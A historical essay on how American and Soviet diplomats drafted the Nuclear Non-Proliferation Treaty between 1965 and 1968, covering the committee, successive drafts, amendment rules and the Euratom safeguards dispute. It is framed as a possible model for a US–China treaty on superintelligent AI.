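# How the United States and the Soviet Union Drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965–1968, and What It Suggests for a Treaty on Superintelligent AI

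## The treaty, the committee and the two co-chairmen

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promise not to pass their weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire such weapons, and they open their civil nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it came into force on 5 March 1970. About 190 states now belong to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

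The drafting took about three years. American and Soviet diplomats worked out much of the wording in private, then amended it when allies and non-aligned states objected. The United States and China might one day use the same procedure for a treaty limiting superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), drafting it together before presenting it to other countries. How good a model the NPT is depends a good deal on who really shaped its text.

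### Why the spread of weapons became urgent

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China became the fifth in October 1964. US officials had expected the Chinese test. That August the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which led the American side of the negotiation, warned the rest of the government that a Chinese bomb would push other countries to build their own, for security or prestige, and that the United States might soon face 10 nuclear powers, and later 20. Robert Lambert gives these figures in ACDA's once-secret official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (U.S. Department of State, 2018).

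Other American estimates were similar. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that US intelligence in the mid-1960s thought as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. In February 1966, State Department planners considered India, Japan, West Germany, Israel and Sweden, among other potential nuclear powers. These were guesses about what governments might do. Only five more countries built nuclear weapons (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa later gave them up. Scholars still disagree about how much of the difference the treaty explains.

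The guesses were alarming because one new nuclear power might lead to another. ACDA argued in May 1964 that if India, Israel or Sweden started making weapons, West Germany would no longer be content with a share in the Multilateral Force, the jointly owned NATO nuclear force that Washington was then promoting. Moscow feared a West German bomb more than any other outcome. India, with a hostile nuclear China on its border, seemed the most likely to go first. An interagency committee under Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson considered four policies towards India: help it build a bomb, prepare sanctions to prevent one, reinforce its stated policy of peaceful use, or do nothing. The committee chose the third and proposed private assurances of American support if China attacked.

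In November 1964, five weeks after the Chinese test, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked his colleagues whether the United States should go on opposing proliferation at all. He wondered whether Japan and India might sometimes be better off with nuclear weapons of their own. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, saw no alternative to the existing policy, because the United States would lose control under any other. The United States continued to oppose proliferation.

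### What the Irish resolution asked for

The idea of a treaty predated the Chinese bomb. Ireland took the lead on the subject at the United Nations in 1959, and on 4 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted the Irish resolution that later negotiators used as their starting point. The Assembly called on all states to use their "best endeavours" to conclude an agreement. Nuclear states would undertake not to relinquish control of nuclear weapons to states without them, or pass on the information needed to make them. The other states would undertake not to manufacture such weapons or otherwise acquire control of them.

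That is roughly the content of the treaty's first two articles. The Irish resolution contained no duty to disarm, no right to civil nuclear technology and no promise of protection for countries that gave up the bomb. It mentioned inspection only in its preamble. Ronan, an Irish delegate, told Dublin the day after the vote that his delegation had moved the reference to inspection there "in deference to the Soviet Union" (*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, 1961).

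The Irish also avoided the question of American weapons on allied soil, which would hold up the treaty for years, and declined to co-sponsor a Swedish proposal that raised it. Washington did not object to the Irish wording because it allowed a country to host American warheads as long as the United States kept "control" of them. The Ukrainian foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, complained about this gap but supported the draft anyway. France would have abstained in a vote, but Ronan and his colleagues persuaded its delegation to accept adoption by acclamation instead. The Assembly was formally unanimous, but Washington believed that the future agreement would permit the Multilateral Force, while Moscow insisted that it must not.

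### The Eighteen-Nation Committee

Washington and Moscow also created the body in which the drafting took place. On 28 November 1961 the General Assembly, on India's initiative, urged the two governments to agree on the membership of a disarmament committee. Two weeks later their delegates, Adlai Stevenson and Valerian Zorin, presented a list together, and on 20 December the Assembly endorsed it without a vote. The two governments had taken an earlier committee of ten states, five from each alliance, and added eight non-aligned ones:

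- **NATO:** the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Italy.
- **Warsaw Pact:** the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.
- **Non-aligned:** Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

Most delegates were pleased, but the United Nations' minutes, *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961), record one sharp complaint. Argentina's delegate objected to the way the two powers had proposed and then dropped names, and he rejected any sorting of countries into "viable" and "non-viable". He feared it would set a precedent. Nigeria's delegate was more cheerful, and said that agreement between the two major powers had brought everyone else into agreement. He expected his country to act as an impartial observer and keep the two camps from clashing, though by the end of the NPT negotiation the non-aligned members were doing more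 than that.

The American and Soviet delegates served as permanent co-chairmen, while the daily chairmanship rotated among all the members. Any delegation could speak on any subject at any time. Several attempts to set up working groups failed, which left full meetings, occasional informal meetings, and the co-chairmen's private meetings. Seventeen delegations reading out prepared positions could not easily agree on the wording of a clause, so that work tended to fall to the co-chairmen. According to the U.S. Department of State's account, the subjects discussed usually reflected either the co-chairmen's interests or General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly, to which the committee reported, therefore gave the other states a second way to influence the talks.

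The delegations numbered seventeen because France never took its seat. President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise and wanted direct talks among the five nuclear powers, which the others refused. China belonged neither to the committee nor to the United Nations, and it declared that it would not take part in a committee that had not invited it. Two of the five nuclear powers were therefore missing throughout. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had told Rusk in September 1963 that an agreement would be worth having without either of them. West Germany wanted Chinese adherence as a condition. Adrian Fisher, ACDA's deputy director, answered in June 1964 that to insist on China would mean writing off the treaty. (France and China both joined in 1992.)

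West Germany and Japan had no seat on the committee either, though both came up in every American discussion of who might build a bomb next. Japan wanted a seat, and the United States tried without success to get the Soviet Union to agree. Both countries had to press their views through the American delegation or through allies on the committee.

William Foster, ACDA's director, usually led that delegation, and Fisher took his place when he was away. George Bunn, the agency's general counsel, and Samuel De Palma, an assistant director, stood in for both. Alexei Roshchin was the Soviet co-chairman for most of the decisive period. Their superiors, Rusk and Gromyko, took up the hardest questions directly. Foster's agency had to put its proposals to a Committee of Principals, which included the Secretaries of State and Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the CIA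 and the Atomic Energy Commission. If its members could not agree, the question could go to President Johnson. In 1964 the State Department and the Joint Chiefs repeatedly blocked or delayed ACDA's proposals, chiefly to protect the Multilateral Force.

### The articles and their numbers

The finished treaty has a preamble and eleven articles. Writers cite the articles by number, but the numbers changed between the drafts of August 1967 and January 1968, so those in older documents may not match the finished treaty. The third column below follows the key in the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), an index to the committee's papers.

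| Final article | Content | Number in August 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. | I |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, and not to seek help in making them. | II |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. | III (blank) |
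| IV | All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment, materials and information for it. | IV |
| V | Non-nuclear-weapon parties may share, without discrimination, in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation. | none |
| VI | All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. | none |
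| VII | Groups of states remain free to conclude treaties that keep their regions clear of nuclear weapons. | none |
| VIII | The parties may amend the treaty, and they hold a conference to review its operation five years after it enters into force. | V |
| IX | States join by signing and ratifying, and the treaty takes effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty others have ratified. | VI |
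| X | A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and after 25 years a conference decides how long the treaty will continue. | VII |

Article XI, formerly Article VIII, covers the treaty's official languages and the deposit of its text. Article IX contains the 1967 cut-off date that separates nuclear-weapon states from non-nuclear-weapon states.

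In October 1967 "Article V" referred to the article on amendments and review, but by February 1968 it referred to the one on peaceful explosions. Three of the 1968 articles had no earlier number. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the UN yearbook chapter for 1967, shows that the August 1967 preamble already contained statements on their subjects, which were peaceful explosions, ending the arms race and regional treaties. Over the winter these subjects moved from the preamble, which mostly states intentions, to the numbered articles, where the parties take on obligations. Who got them moved, and how much the move was worth, is one of the main points in dispute.

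### Four readings, and the records behind them

There are four broad ways to read this history. The first is that a private bargain between Washington and Moscow produced the treaty, and the other negotiations settled only details. The second is that America's NATO allies, above all West Germany and Italy, had the most influence, through American negotiators who worked their worries into the text. The third is that the non-aligned members of the committee won real obligations from the nuclear powers, most importantly Article VI. The fourth is that the nuclear powers imposed the treaty on everyone else.

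The evidence for all four is lopsided. The committee's verbatim records are the most balanced source, since they include every delegation, and the UN index shows who spoke on which article and when. But the records cover only speeches in full meetings. For the co-chairmen's private conversations, historians depend mostly on American cables and memoranda, which are plentiful but slanted. The National Security Archive cautions that many of its documents reflect only the State Department's view, with little from ACDA or the White House. In 2008 it noted that nobody had yet written a comprehensive international history of the negotiation.

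ACDA's official history fills part of that gap. Lambert had access to secret papers, and his footnotes identify the memorandum or telegram he was using. But he was writing the agency's account of its own success, and he tends to show ACDA reaching the right position before the State Department. He also makes mistakes, such as saying that the United States and most NATO countries voted against the Irish resolution of 1960. The voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960), shows 68 votes in favour, 26 abstentions and none against.

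The Soviet record is much thinner. An American telegram is the source for Gromyko's statement to Rusk in December 1964 that Moscow would regard the Multilateral Force in any form as a "hostile act". Such documents are decent evidence of what Soviet diplomats said and when they gave way, but weaker evidence of why, so any account of Soviet motives, including the ones that follow, deserves some suspicion.

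### Chronology, 1965–1970

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 August 1965 | The United States puts a draft treaty before the Eighteen-Nation Committee. |
| September 1965 | The Soviet Union submits a rival draft to the General Assembly. |
| 19 November 1965 | The General Assembly passes a resolution in support of a treaty. |
| 27 January – 10 May 1966 | The committee discusses the rival drafts without agreement. |
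| 14 June – 25 August 1966 | The committee meets again, still without an agreed text. |
| Autumn 1966 | American and Soviet officials hold private talks on the central obligations. |
| 21 February – 23 March 1967 | The committee holds a short session while Washington consults its allies. |
| 18 May 1967 | The committee opens the session, lasting until 14 December, in which it receives an agreed draft. |
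| 24 August 1967 | The co-chairmen table separate but identical drafts, with Article III blank. |
| 18 January 1968 | The co-chairmen table revised identical drafts, with a safeguards article and the new Articles V, VI and VII. |
| 11 March 1968 | The co-chairmen submit a joint draft with further changes. |
| 14 March 1968 | The committee sends its report and the draft to the General Assembly. |
| 26 April – 10 June 1968 | The Assembly's First Committee debates the treaty. |
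| 12 June 1968 | The General Assembly commends the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. |
| 1 July 1968 | The treaty opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington. |
| 5 March 1970 | The treaty enters into force. |

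## How the co-chairmen tabled identical drafts with one article blank

By April 1967 Washington and Moscow had agreed on Articles I and II, the promises not to hand over nuclear weapons and not to acquire them. They still disagreed about who should inspect civil nuclear plants in Western Europe and how the parties could amend the treaty. The Eighteen-Nation Committee was to reconvene on 18 May. The fullest account of the next few months is the U.S. Department of State's ACDA history.

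### A draft with gaps

Foster and Roshchin exchanged drafts in Geneva on 25 April. The brief Soviet Article III required every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The American version made room for Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which had its own inspectors and would get three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA. Roshchin replied that Moscow could not accept Euratom's safeguards in the treaty even if the IAEA verified them, and he feared that there would be no treaty.

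The Soviet draft also counted as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had produced a nuclear device by the day the treaty opened for signature. A country without a device could therefore still have qualified by producing one before that day. The finished treaty ruled this out by setting a cut-off date that had already passed.

Washington soon saw that it could not settle safeguards and amendments before 18 May, so it proposed to table a joint draft containing the agreed articles, with gaps for the rest. American officials worried that the public would blame them and their allies for any further delay, and wanted other governments to have a text to study before the General Assembly met in the autumn. West Germany and Italy disliked the idea but gave way on 17 May, while insisting that the draft did not commit them.

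Roshchin seemed surprised when Foster put this to him the next day, and he asked Moscow for instructions. On 20 May he returned with a new Soviet draft. Articles I and II were unchanged, but almost everything else had moved away from the American position. The draft rejected the American proposals on safeguards and amendments. It also omitted a preamble clause supporting automated safeguards, which Washington hoped would make inspection easier for other countries to accept. It included a preamble paragraph mentioning a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, which the Americans called the "ban the bomb" clause, and a new article on peaceful nuclear energy. Another new article contained the Kosygin proposal, named after the Soviet premier, which pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. The pledge would not have covered West Germany, which had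 American warheads on its soil.

Foster called this a long step backwards and predicted a long summer of negotiating. He reminded Roshchin that their earlier agreements had all been *ad referendum*, meaning provisional until the two governments approved them. Roshchin answered that the same was true for his side, so neither man could hold the other to anything he had accepted so far.

At their next meeting Foster refused to take the Soviet draft to the allies because they would conclude that Moscow did not want a treaty. He offered again to table the agreed articles and leave everything else blank. Roshchin objected that so many blanks would reduce the treaty to joint recommendations by the co-chairmen. He said he might recommend a blank for safeguards, but they had to settle the amendment clause first.

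### The quarrel of 27 May and the June package

On 27 May Foster flatly rejected the Kosygin proposal and the "ban the bomb" clause. He offered to consider a modified version of the Soviet article on peaceful uses if Moscow accepted the automated-safeguards clause. With those points settled, he said, the co-chairmen could table the draft and leave both safeguards and amendments blank. Otherwise he saw no use in further discussion. Roshchin conceded nothing. Foster then suggested that they recess again or that each side table its own draft. Roshchin objected that separate drafts would violate the two governments' tacit agreement to work together.

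Roshchin evidently did not want to go back to 1966, when the two governments had defended rival treaties before the other delegations in this same committee. Foster's suggestion was therefore a fairly strong threat. Within days the Soviet delegation showed signs of compromise. The U.S. Department of State's history attributes this to the "jolt" of Foster's firmness, which may be right, though it is also the explanation an American negotiator would prefer.

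By 7 June the co-chairmen had a package:

- The Soviets accepted the automated-safeguards clause and gave up both the "ban the bomb" paragraph and the article containing the Kosygin proposal.
- Foster accepted the Soviet article on peaceful uses, reserving the right to add to it, and a rearrangement of the preamble.
- Instead of a security assurance in the treaty, the co-chairmen would say that they recognised the problem and were considering a General Assembly resolution.
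- The package contained two alternative amendment clauses, for the governments to choose between.
- Article III stayed blank.

Foster told Washington that he had got "the best of this deal". Moscow had dropped the two May additions that Washington most disliked. But it had introduced them only eighteen days earlier and may have done so partly to trade them away, in which case the bargain was more even than it looked.

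In mid-June Rusk authorised Foster to table the draft as a "joint recommendation" of the co-chairmen, a phrase Roshchin had earlier used as a complaint. The two delegates would recommend the same text to the committee without committing any government to it, and each government could still ask for changes. The Americans needed that freedom because President Johnson had promised the West Germans further consultation before any final commitment.

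### Why there were two documents

Gromyko told Rusk on 27 June that his government would soon approve the package, but Moscow then waited six weeks. War had broken out between Israel and its Arab neighbours two days before the co-chairmen finished their draft, and the Soviet Union supported the Arab side. Soviet diplomats in Geneva privately told the Americans that the decision would have to wait until the General Assembly had passed a resolution on the Middle East. They said Moscow found it embarrassing to table the treaty at such a time and was considering a separate but identical text.

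On 7 August Foster said that he was leaving for Washington in two days but would return if Moscow agreed. He had just arrived when Roshchin told George Bunn that Moscow had agreed. It had chosen one of the two amendment clauses and rewritten a preamble paragraph to mention the elimination of national stockpiles of nuclear weapons. It still would not sponsor a joint document, so on 24 August 1967 the committee received two papers, the American ENDC/192 and the Soviet ENDC/193. They had the same preamble and the same eight articles, one of which was blank.

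In May Roshchin had called separate drafts a breach of faith, but in August his government insisted on them. The two positions are compatible if his concern was the wording. Submitting identical texts as two papers kept the partnership intact and let Moscow avoid being seen to share a document with Washington. The war in the Middle East is a plausible reason for the Soviet position in August, but probably not the only one, because Moscow again wanted separate papers in January 1968, seven months after the war. The co-chairmen did not produce a single joint draft until March.

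### What the blank achieved

Leaving Article III blank allowed the co-chairmen to take the rest of the treaty out of private talks, so other governments could read it and propose changes. According to the United Nations, every member of the committee welcomed the submission, but only four of the fifteen other delegations taking part (Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland) supported the text without reservations. In the months that followed, twelve governments sent in amendments or comments, including Japan and Switzerland, which had no seats on the committee.

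The blank also protected West Germany by avoiding a debate over rival safeguards articles. In May its diplomats had wanted Washington to table a revised version of the American article. Rusk replied that if both sides tabled their versions, only Italy and the United States would support the American one, and Fisher added that West Germany would get the blame. Rusk also told Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, in a personal message that a separate American draft would jeopardize what Moscow had already accepted and let the Soviets introduce clauses that neither Washington nor Bonn could stand. Gromyko told Rusk in June that he would rather submit a complete treaty.

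Sweden promptly proposed its own text for the blank Article III, which would gradually have extended IAEA safeguards to the nuclear powers' civil plants as well. Washington found this unhelpful. The blank caused a more serious problem in November. By then the co-chairmen had privately agreed on answers to several of the amendments, chiefly Mexico's, and planned to table them on the 30th. On the 28th Roshchin told Samuel De Palma that Moscow had forbidden this until they had settled Article III, because new concessions might bring more amendments. The other members had already waited for two months or more. At an informal meeting on 16 November, the Romanian delegate had declared that dialogue was non-existent. Afterwards the Swedes told the Americans that the non-aligned members shared this view and feared the Soviets would try to ram a finished treaty through the committee without discussion.

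Both sides delayed partly for tactical reasons. In May Foster had wanted to save the article on peaceful uses as a later concession, so that non-nuclear countries would argue about that and not about compulsory inspection. In October the Soviets suggested keeping a Japanese proposal on review conferences in reserve until the treaty reached the General Assembly. So the co-chairmen had not always resisted the changes they announced late, after another government had asked for them. This makes it harder to judge anyone else's influence from the dates of the drafts alone.

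### The amendment clause

Roshchin had insisted on settling the amendment clause because it determined who could change the rest of the treaty. The two sides had earlier agreed that no amendment could pass without the consent of the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, and that an amendment ratified by a majority would bind all parties. In April 1967 the Americans changed their position. Many non-nuclear governments had protested against the veto, and the recent Outer Space Treaty did not include one. The new American draft would have let a simple majority of the parties amend the treaty, with each amendment binding only the states that ratified it.

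The Soviets asked what would happen if a majority voted to allow a Multilateral Force, or to let non-nuclear states have nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. Under the American clause, other countries could have loosened the prohibitions the two powers had spent years negotiating. Roshchin also disliked the idea of parties to the same treaty having different obligations.

West Germany had the opposite worry, that other states might impose amendments on it. As a compromise, Britain suggested extending the veto to every party with a seat on the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body. The June package offered both solutions. The first alternative gave a veto only to nuclear-weapon states but did not bind a country that had not ratified the amendment. The second gave Board members a veto as well, and bound every party once the required majority had ratified. Washington preferred the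 first and thought the Soviet delegation did too, but Moscow chose the second.

Romania and Brazil then objected to being bound by amendments they had not ratified. The Soviets gave way on this in January 1968, and the finished Article VIII combines the protections in the two alternatives. A majority of the parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA Board. Even then, the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Romania and Brazil deserve some credit for this last provision, although the Americans had proposed it the previous April. The nuclear powers kept their veto despite every objection, and the parties have never amended the treaty.

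The co-chairmen guarded Articles I and II in the same way during the negotiation. The United Arab Republic wanted to forbid non-nuclear states to help one another build weapons, and to oblige each nuclear power to ensure that no private person or organisation under its jurisdiction promoted proliferation. The Soviet Union was willing to accept both changes, but the United States was not, partly because a duty to police private activity raised questions about free speech under the American constitution. The Soviets let the matter drop to avoid reopening the two articles, and in early 1968 both co-chairmen spoke publicly against the proposals. Although the text committed no government, other countries found it very hard to change in practice.

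### From eight articles to eleven

The United States, its Euratom allies and the Soviet Union argued for months over Euratom's role before they settled Article III, the last obstacle to a full draft. According to the next part of the ACDA history (U.S. Department of State, 2018), Roshchin said on 15 January 1968 that Moscow would accept the American text if Fisher formally repeated an earlier assurance about IAEA control. On the 17th Fisher offered a package that included a Soviet clause on the treaty's duration. Roshchin accepted on the morning of the 18th, and at three o'clock that afternoon they tabled the drafts, again as separate and identical papers. The papers kept their old numbers with "Rev.1" added. Fisher reminded Roshchin that the text still committed no government.

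American officials guessed, without direct evidence, that Moscow had moved because a complete text would be easier to defend against amendments and because a conference of non-nuclear states was coming in August.

The January draft was the largest revision of the four texts. It filled in Article III, added articles on three subjects from the preamble, and changed the existing articles on peaceful uses, amendment, entry into force and duration. The other three existing articles, including Articles I and II, stayed the same.

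In March the changes were much smaller. Moscow delayed its reply until after a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia on 6 and 7 March, where it failed to persuade Romania to endorse the treaty. On 10 March Roshchin accepted a British amendment and a set of Swedish ones, which altered the disarmament article and the review conference provisions and added a preamble paragraph on ending nuclear tests. The next day the United States and the Soviet Union submitted the text jointly for the first time.

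| Text | Form | Articles | Changed, filled or added since the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1967 | Two identical drafts | 8, one blank | (first agreed draft) |
| 18 January 1968 | Two identical drafts | 11 | Eight: III filled; V, VI and VII added; IV, VIII, IX and X altered |
| 11 March 1968 | One joint draft | 11 | Two: VI and VIII |
| 31 May 1968 | One joint draft | 11 | Three: IV, V and IX |

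The table uses the final numbering and leaves out changes to the preamble. Articles I and II are the only articles of substance that all three revisions left unchanged. This is the best evidence in the drafts for the view that a private bargain made the treaty. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the text, because eight of the other nine articles in the finished treaty were blank, absent or different in August 1967, and the ninth, the closing article on languages, was a formality.

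### How the treaty left the committee

The Eighteen-Nation Committee never adopted the treaty. In its interim report of 7 December 1967, it announced substantial progress and, contrary to custom, attached no documents. The co-chairmen wanted to prevent an early debate in the General Assembly, and the other delegations went along despite protests from India and Brazil. Roshchin was not sure the Assembly should have the finished treaty at all. On 2 December he suggested signing it at a high-level meeting in Geneva and sending it to New York afterwards. Foster doubted they could avoid a discussion in the Assembly and saw some psychological advantage in its endorsement.

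The Assembly had some power over the timetable. A preparatory committee of eleven non-nuclear states had recommended a conference of such states for March and April 1968, and twenty-one countries proposed a resolution to that effect. Brazilian and Nigerian diplomats complained of the "run-around" they had received in Geneva. Washington and Moscow feared that the conference would meet before the Assembly could consider the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State, they got the conference postponed to August by agreeing to support the resolution. In a second resolution, the Assembly told the Eighteen-Nation Committee to report in full by 15 March.

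The committee reported one day before that deadline, three days after receiving the joint draft. The co-chairmen tried to put the treaty in the body of the report, but other delegations objected, so it became the first annex. In April Brazil told other governments that the committee had "reached no conclusion", which was accurate. ACDA's historian instead stressed that the discussion had been very thorough, which was true of the January text but hardly of the changes made in March.

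The two governments now canvassed for votes in New York. They wanted signatures before the August conference, and Washington also wanted the Senate to act before the presidential election campaign took up its attention. In mid-April ACDA counted 22 countries in favour and 26 probably in favour. Most Latin American and African governments were avoiding a commitment.

The last changes to the text date from 31 May 1968. The Assembly adopted its resolution, with the finished text annexed, on 12 June. The record of the debate is consistent with the May date, since the Dutch delegate was still discussing "the present draft treaty" on 6 May and the Assembly's First Committee finished its work on 10 June. The revision strengthened the articles on peaceful energy and peaceful explosions and added a preamble paragraph recalling the United Nations Charter. It also named the United States, the Soviet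 Union and Britain as the governments that would hold the ratifications, filling a gap left in March.

The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. France abstained, as did Brazil, Burma and India from the non-aligned eight. The other five of the eight voted in favour, as did Romania.

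## The case that NATO allies shaped the text

American and Soviet officials agreed on the wording of Articles I and II in private talks in late 1966, but they did not settle what it permitted. The NATO governments wanted to know whether they could keep their existing nuclear arrangements, and Washington gave them written answers before a draft treaty was ready to submit. Washington went further on safeguards, keeping Moscow waiting for two months in the autumn of 1967 while the allies argued among themselves. These two episodes are the main evidence that the United States negotiated as hard with Bonn, Rome and Brussels as it did with Moscow.

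### Four questions and four answers

NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements dated from December 1957, when the allies agreed to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) explains that the warheads stayed in American custody. In a war, the president could release them to NATO's supreme commander, who was always an American. Until then, no one could fit them to the aircraft, artillery and missiles meant to carry them.

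Articles I and II contain only prohibitions, so they gave no direct answer on whether this could continue. On 28 April 1967 Foster handed Roshchin a paper with four questions that the allies had been asking, together with Washington's replies. According to the U.S. Department of State, the replies were as follows:

- **Delivery systems:** The treaty forbids the transfer of bombs and warheads, and of devices for peaceful explosions, because these could serve as weapons. It does not cover the missiles or aircraft that carry them.
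- **Consultation:** Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence, as long as no weapons or control over them change hands.
- **Deployment:** The United States may keep its own weapons on the territory of non-nuclear allies. This involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer apply.
- **A united Europe:** A new federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. It would have to control its own defence and the foreign policy that went with it, though not every function of government.

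The third answer covers the moment when an American president hands a warhead to an allied crew to use. Washington held that the treaty would have lapsed by then, so it did not have to claim that the handover was not a transfer. The fourth answer gave the allies less than it seemed to, because it also ruled out the transfer of weapons to any "multilateral entity", which meant the Multilateral Force could not own any. West Germany kept only the possibility of one day belonging to a European state that had inherited British or French weapons.

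On 11 May Foster read Roshchin a statement in which Rusk said that the paper was not a secret understanding and that Washington did not need any Soviet comment on it. But the Americans would give the same answers at their Senate hearings, Rusk said, and "very serious problems" would arise if Moscow now took an official position against those answers. Roshchin said that he understood.

Later that month Roshchin replied formally. He said that no unilateral interpretation could bind the Soviet Union, and that the United States bore full responsibility for whatever it had told its allies, including West Germany. Of the American answers, he mentioned only the one on European unity. Roland Timerbaev, another Soviet delegate, doubted that a new state could simply inherit weapons, and thought the parliament of the old nuclear state would have to authorise a transfer. Foster compared a united Europe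 to the United States, which had succeeded thirteen separate states. When Foster pressed him on the other answers, Roshchin said his government was not commenting on whether they were correct.

On 2 June Foster told Roshchin that, as he understood it, no country could impose its interpretation on another without that country's consent, and they could proceed on that basis. Roshchin remarked that it might be better to agree on important interpretations in advance, but neither side tried to. Nobody wrote down why, though the reason is fairly plain. An agreed interpretation would have required Moscow to approve in writing of American warheads in West Germany. An open Soviet rejection would probably have lost the treaty its support in Bonn, and perhaps in the Senate. Gromyko had already indicated in the 1966 talks that NATO's arrangements were America's own business if no weapons changed hands.

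According to the U.S. Department of State, Britain's ambassador to NATO, Bernard Burrows, said in September that Moscow might tolerate interpretations it could never accept as treaty language, as it had with the first two articles. He thought an ambiguous text on safeguards might therefore help the West.

### Who should inspect Euratom's plants

The Soviet draft of Article III required IAEA safeguards and left out Euratom. Of Euratom's six members, only France had nuclear weapons. The others were West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Soviet diplomats dismissed Euratom's system as "self-inspection", and Gromyko complained of verification *en famille*. The objection was reasonable, since allies, including West Germany, would have been checking one another.

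The Euratom states had a legal objection to the Soviet draft. Foster explained to Roshchin in August that Euratom owned all the fissionable material used for peaceful purposes in its member countries. Host-country officials could not inspect four of its plants without its consent. The states also had political and commercial worries. Bonn feared that IAEA inspection would break up Euratom's own system, set back European integration and leave France free of any controls. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, thought that nuclear investment would then move to France.

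France made a solution harder. In June 1967 its ambassador in Washington told Fisher that the other five Euratom members were free to make their own agreements with the IAEA, but that France would accept no IAEA safeguards on its territory and would take no part in any arrangement between the IAEA and Euratom. The American ambassador in Brussels reported that this ruled out a joint agreement, and that none of the five would make a separate one. In September the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, said that Euratom could not act without France. American diplomats were never sure how firmly he meant it, and decided not to press the matter.

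The most useful idea came from Belgium. In July its diplomats suggested that each non-nuclear state make its agreement with the IAEA "either individually or in association with other States". Euratom could then negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty, so Moscow would not have to recognise it. The Belgians also proposed that the five not ratify until Euratom had a satisfactory agreement. They wanted to avoid what the diplomats called a guillotine, a deadline after which IAEA inspections would begin whether or not Euratom had reached an agreement.

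The Soviets were interested. In August one of their diplomats told a British colleague that Euratom was useful for keeping the Germans from making nuclear weapons, and that Belgian or Dutch inspectors would probably be reliable in German plants. On 1 September Roshchin offered a compromise under which countries could make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Negotiations on these agreements would begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and end within another eighteen months.

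That phrase is in the final Article III, so Belgium, a small ally, can claim a large part in the formula, even though it came in a Soviet draft. Another source was the Tlatelolco treaty of February 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. It already allowed individual or "multilateral" agreements with the IAEA, and Timerbaev had reacted well in June when other delegates pointed this out.

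### Two months waiting for the allies

Foster thought Roshchin's compromise was the best Washington could get, but the allies objected to it. West Germany complained that it covered nuclear plants as well as nuclear materials, and that "together with other States" might not include Euratom, a supranational body. Gaja called the compromise a "little half step" and considered it worse than the earlier American draft. Washington also consulted Japan, which was outside NATO. Japan's ambassador said that Japanese industry disliked the existing IAEA rules, and feared that the treaty would freeze them in place and let the Soviets demand inspection of every plant.

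American officials disagreed about how long to wait. Foster and Fisher wanted to set deadlines, because the General Assembly was already meeting and a blank article would invite other countries to fill it. The State Department's European bureau and George McGhee, the ambassador in Bonn, thought that forcing the Germans would do more harm than waiting would. On 5 October Washington told the NATO capitals, without setting a deadline, that it could accept the Soviet draft as it stood but would seek improvements.

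Brandt replied in a personal letter to Rusk that West Germany had already given up first its demand that inspection apply to every country and then its demand for equal treatment under the treaty. He called the earlier American draft "the extreme position beyond which we cannot go" without serious consequences. Others in his government were more hostile. The day before, two of his colleagues had reportedly advised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to sink the treaty, and Brandt had persuaded him to take a more moderate line.

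On 24 October the foreign ministers of the five non-nuclear Euratom states agreed on five principles. Safeguards should apply to materials, not plants. Euratom and the IAEA should reach an agreement under which the IAEA would verify Euratom's own safeguards. Nuclear fuel supplies should continue in the meantime, and there should be no deadline after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. A week later the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, finally let the Americans go ahead, on the understanding that the allies were not committed to the result.

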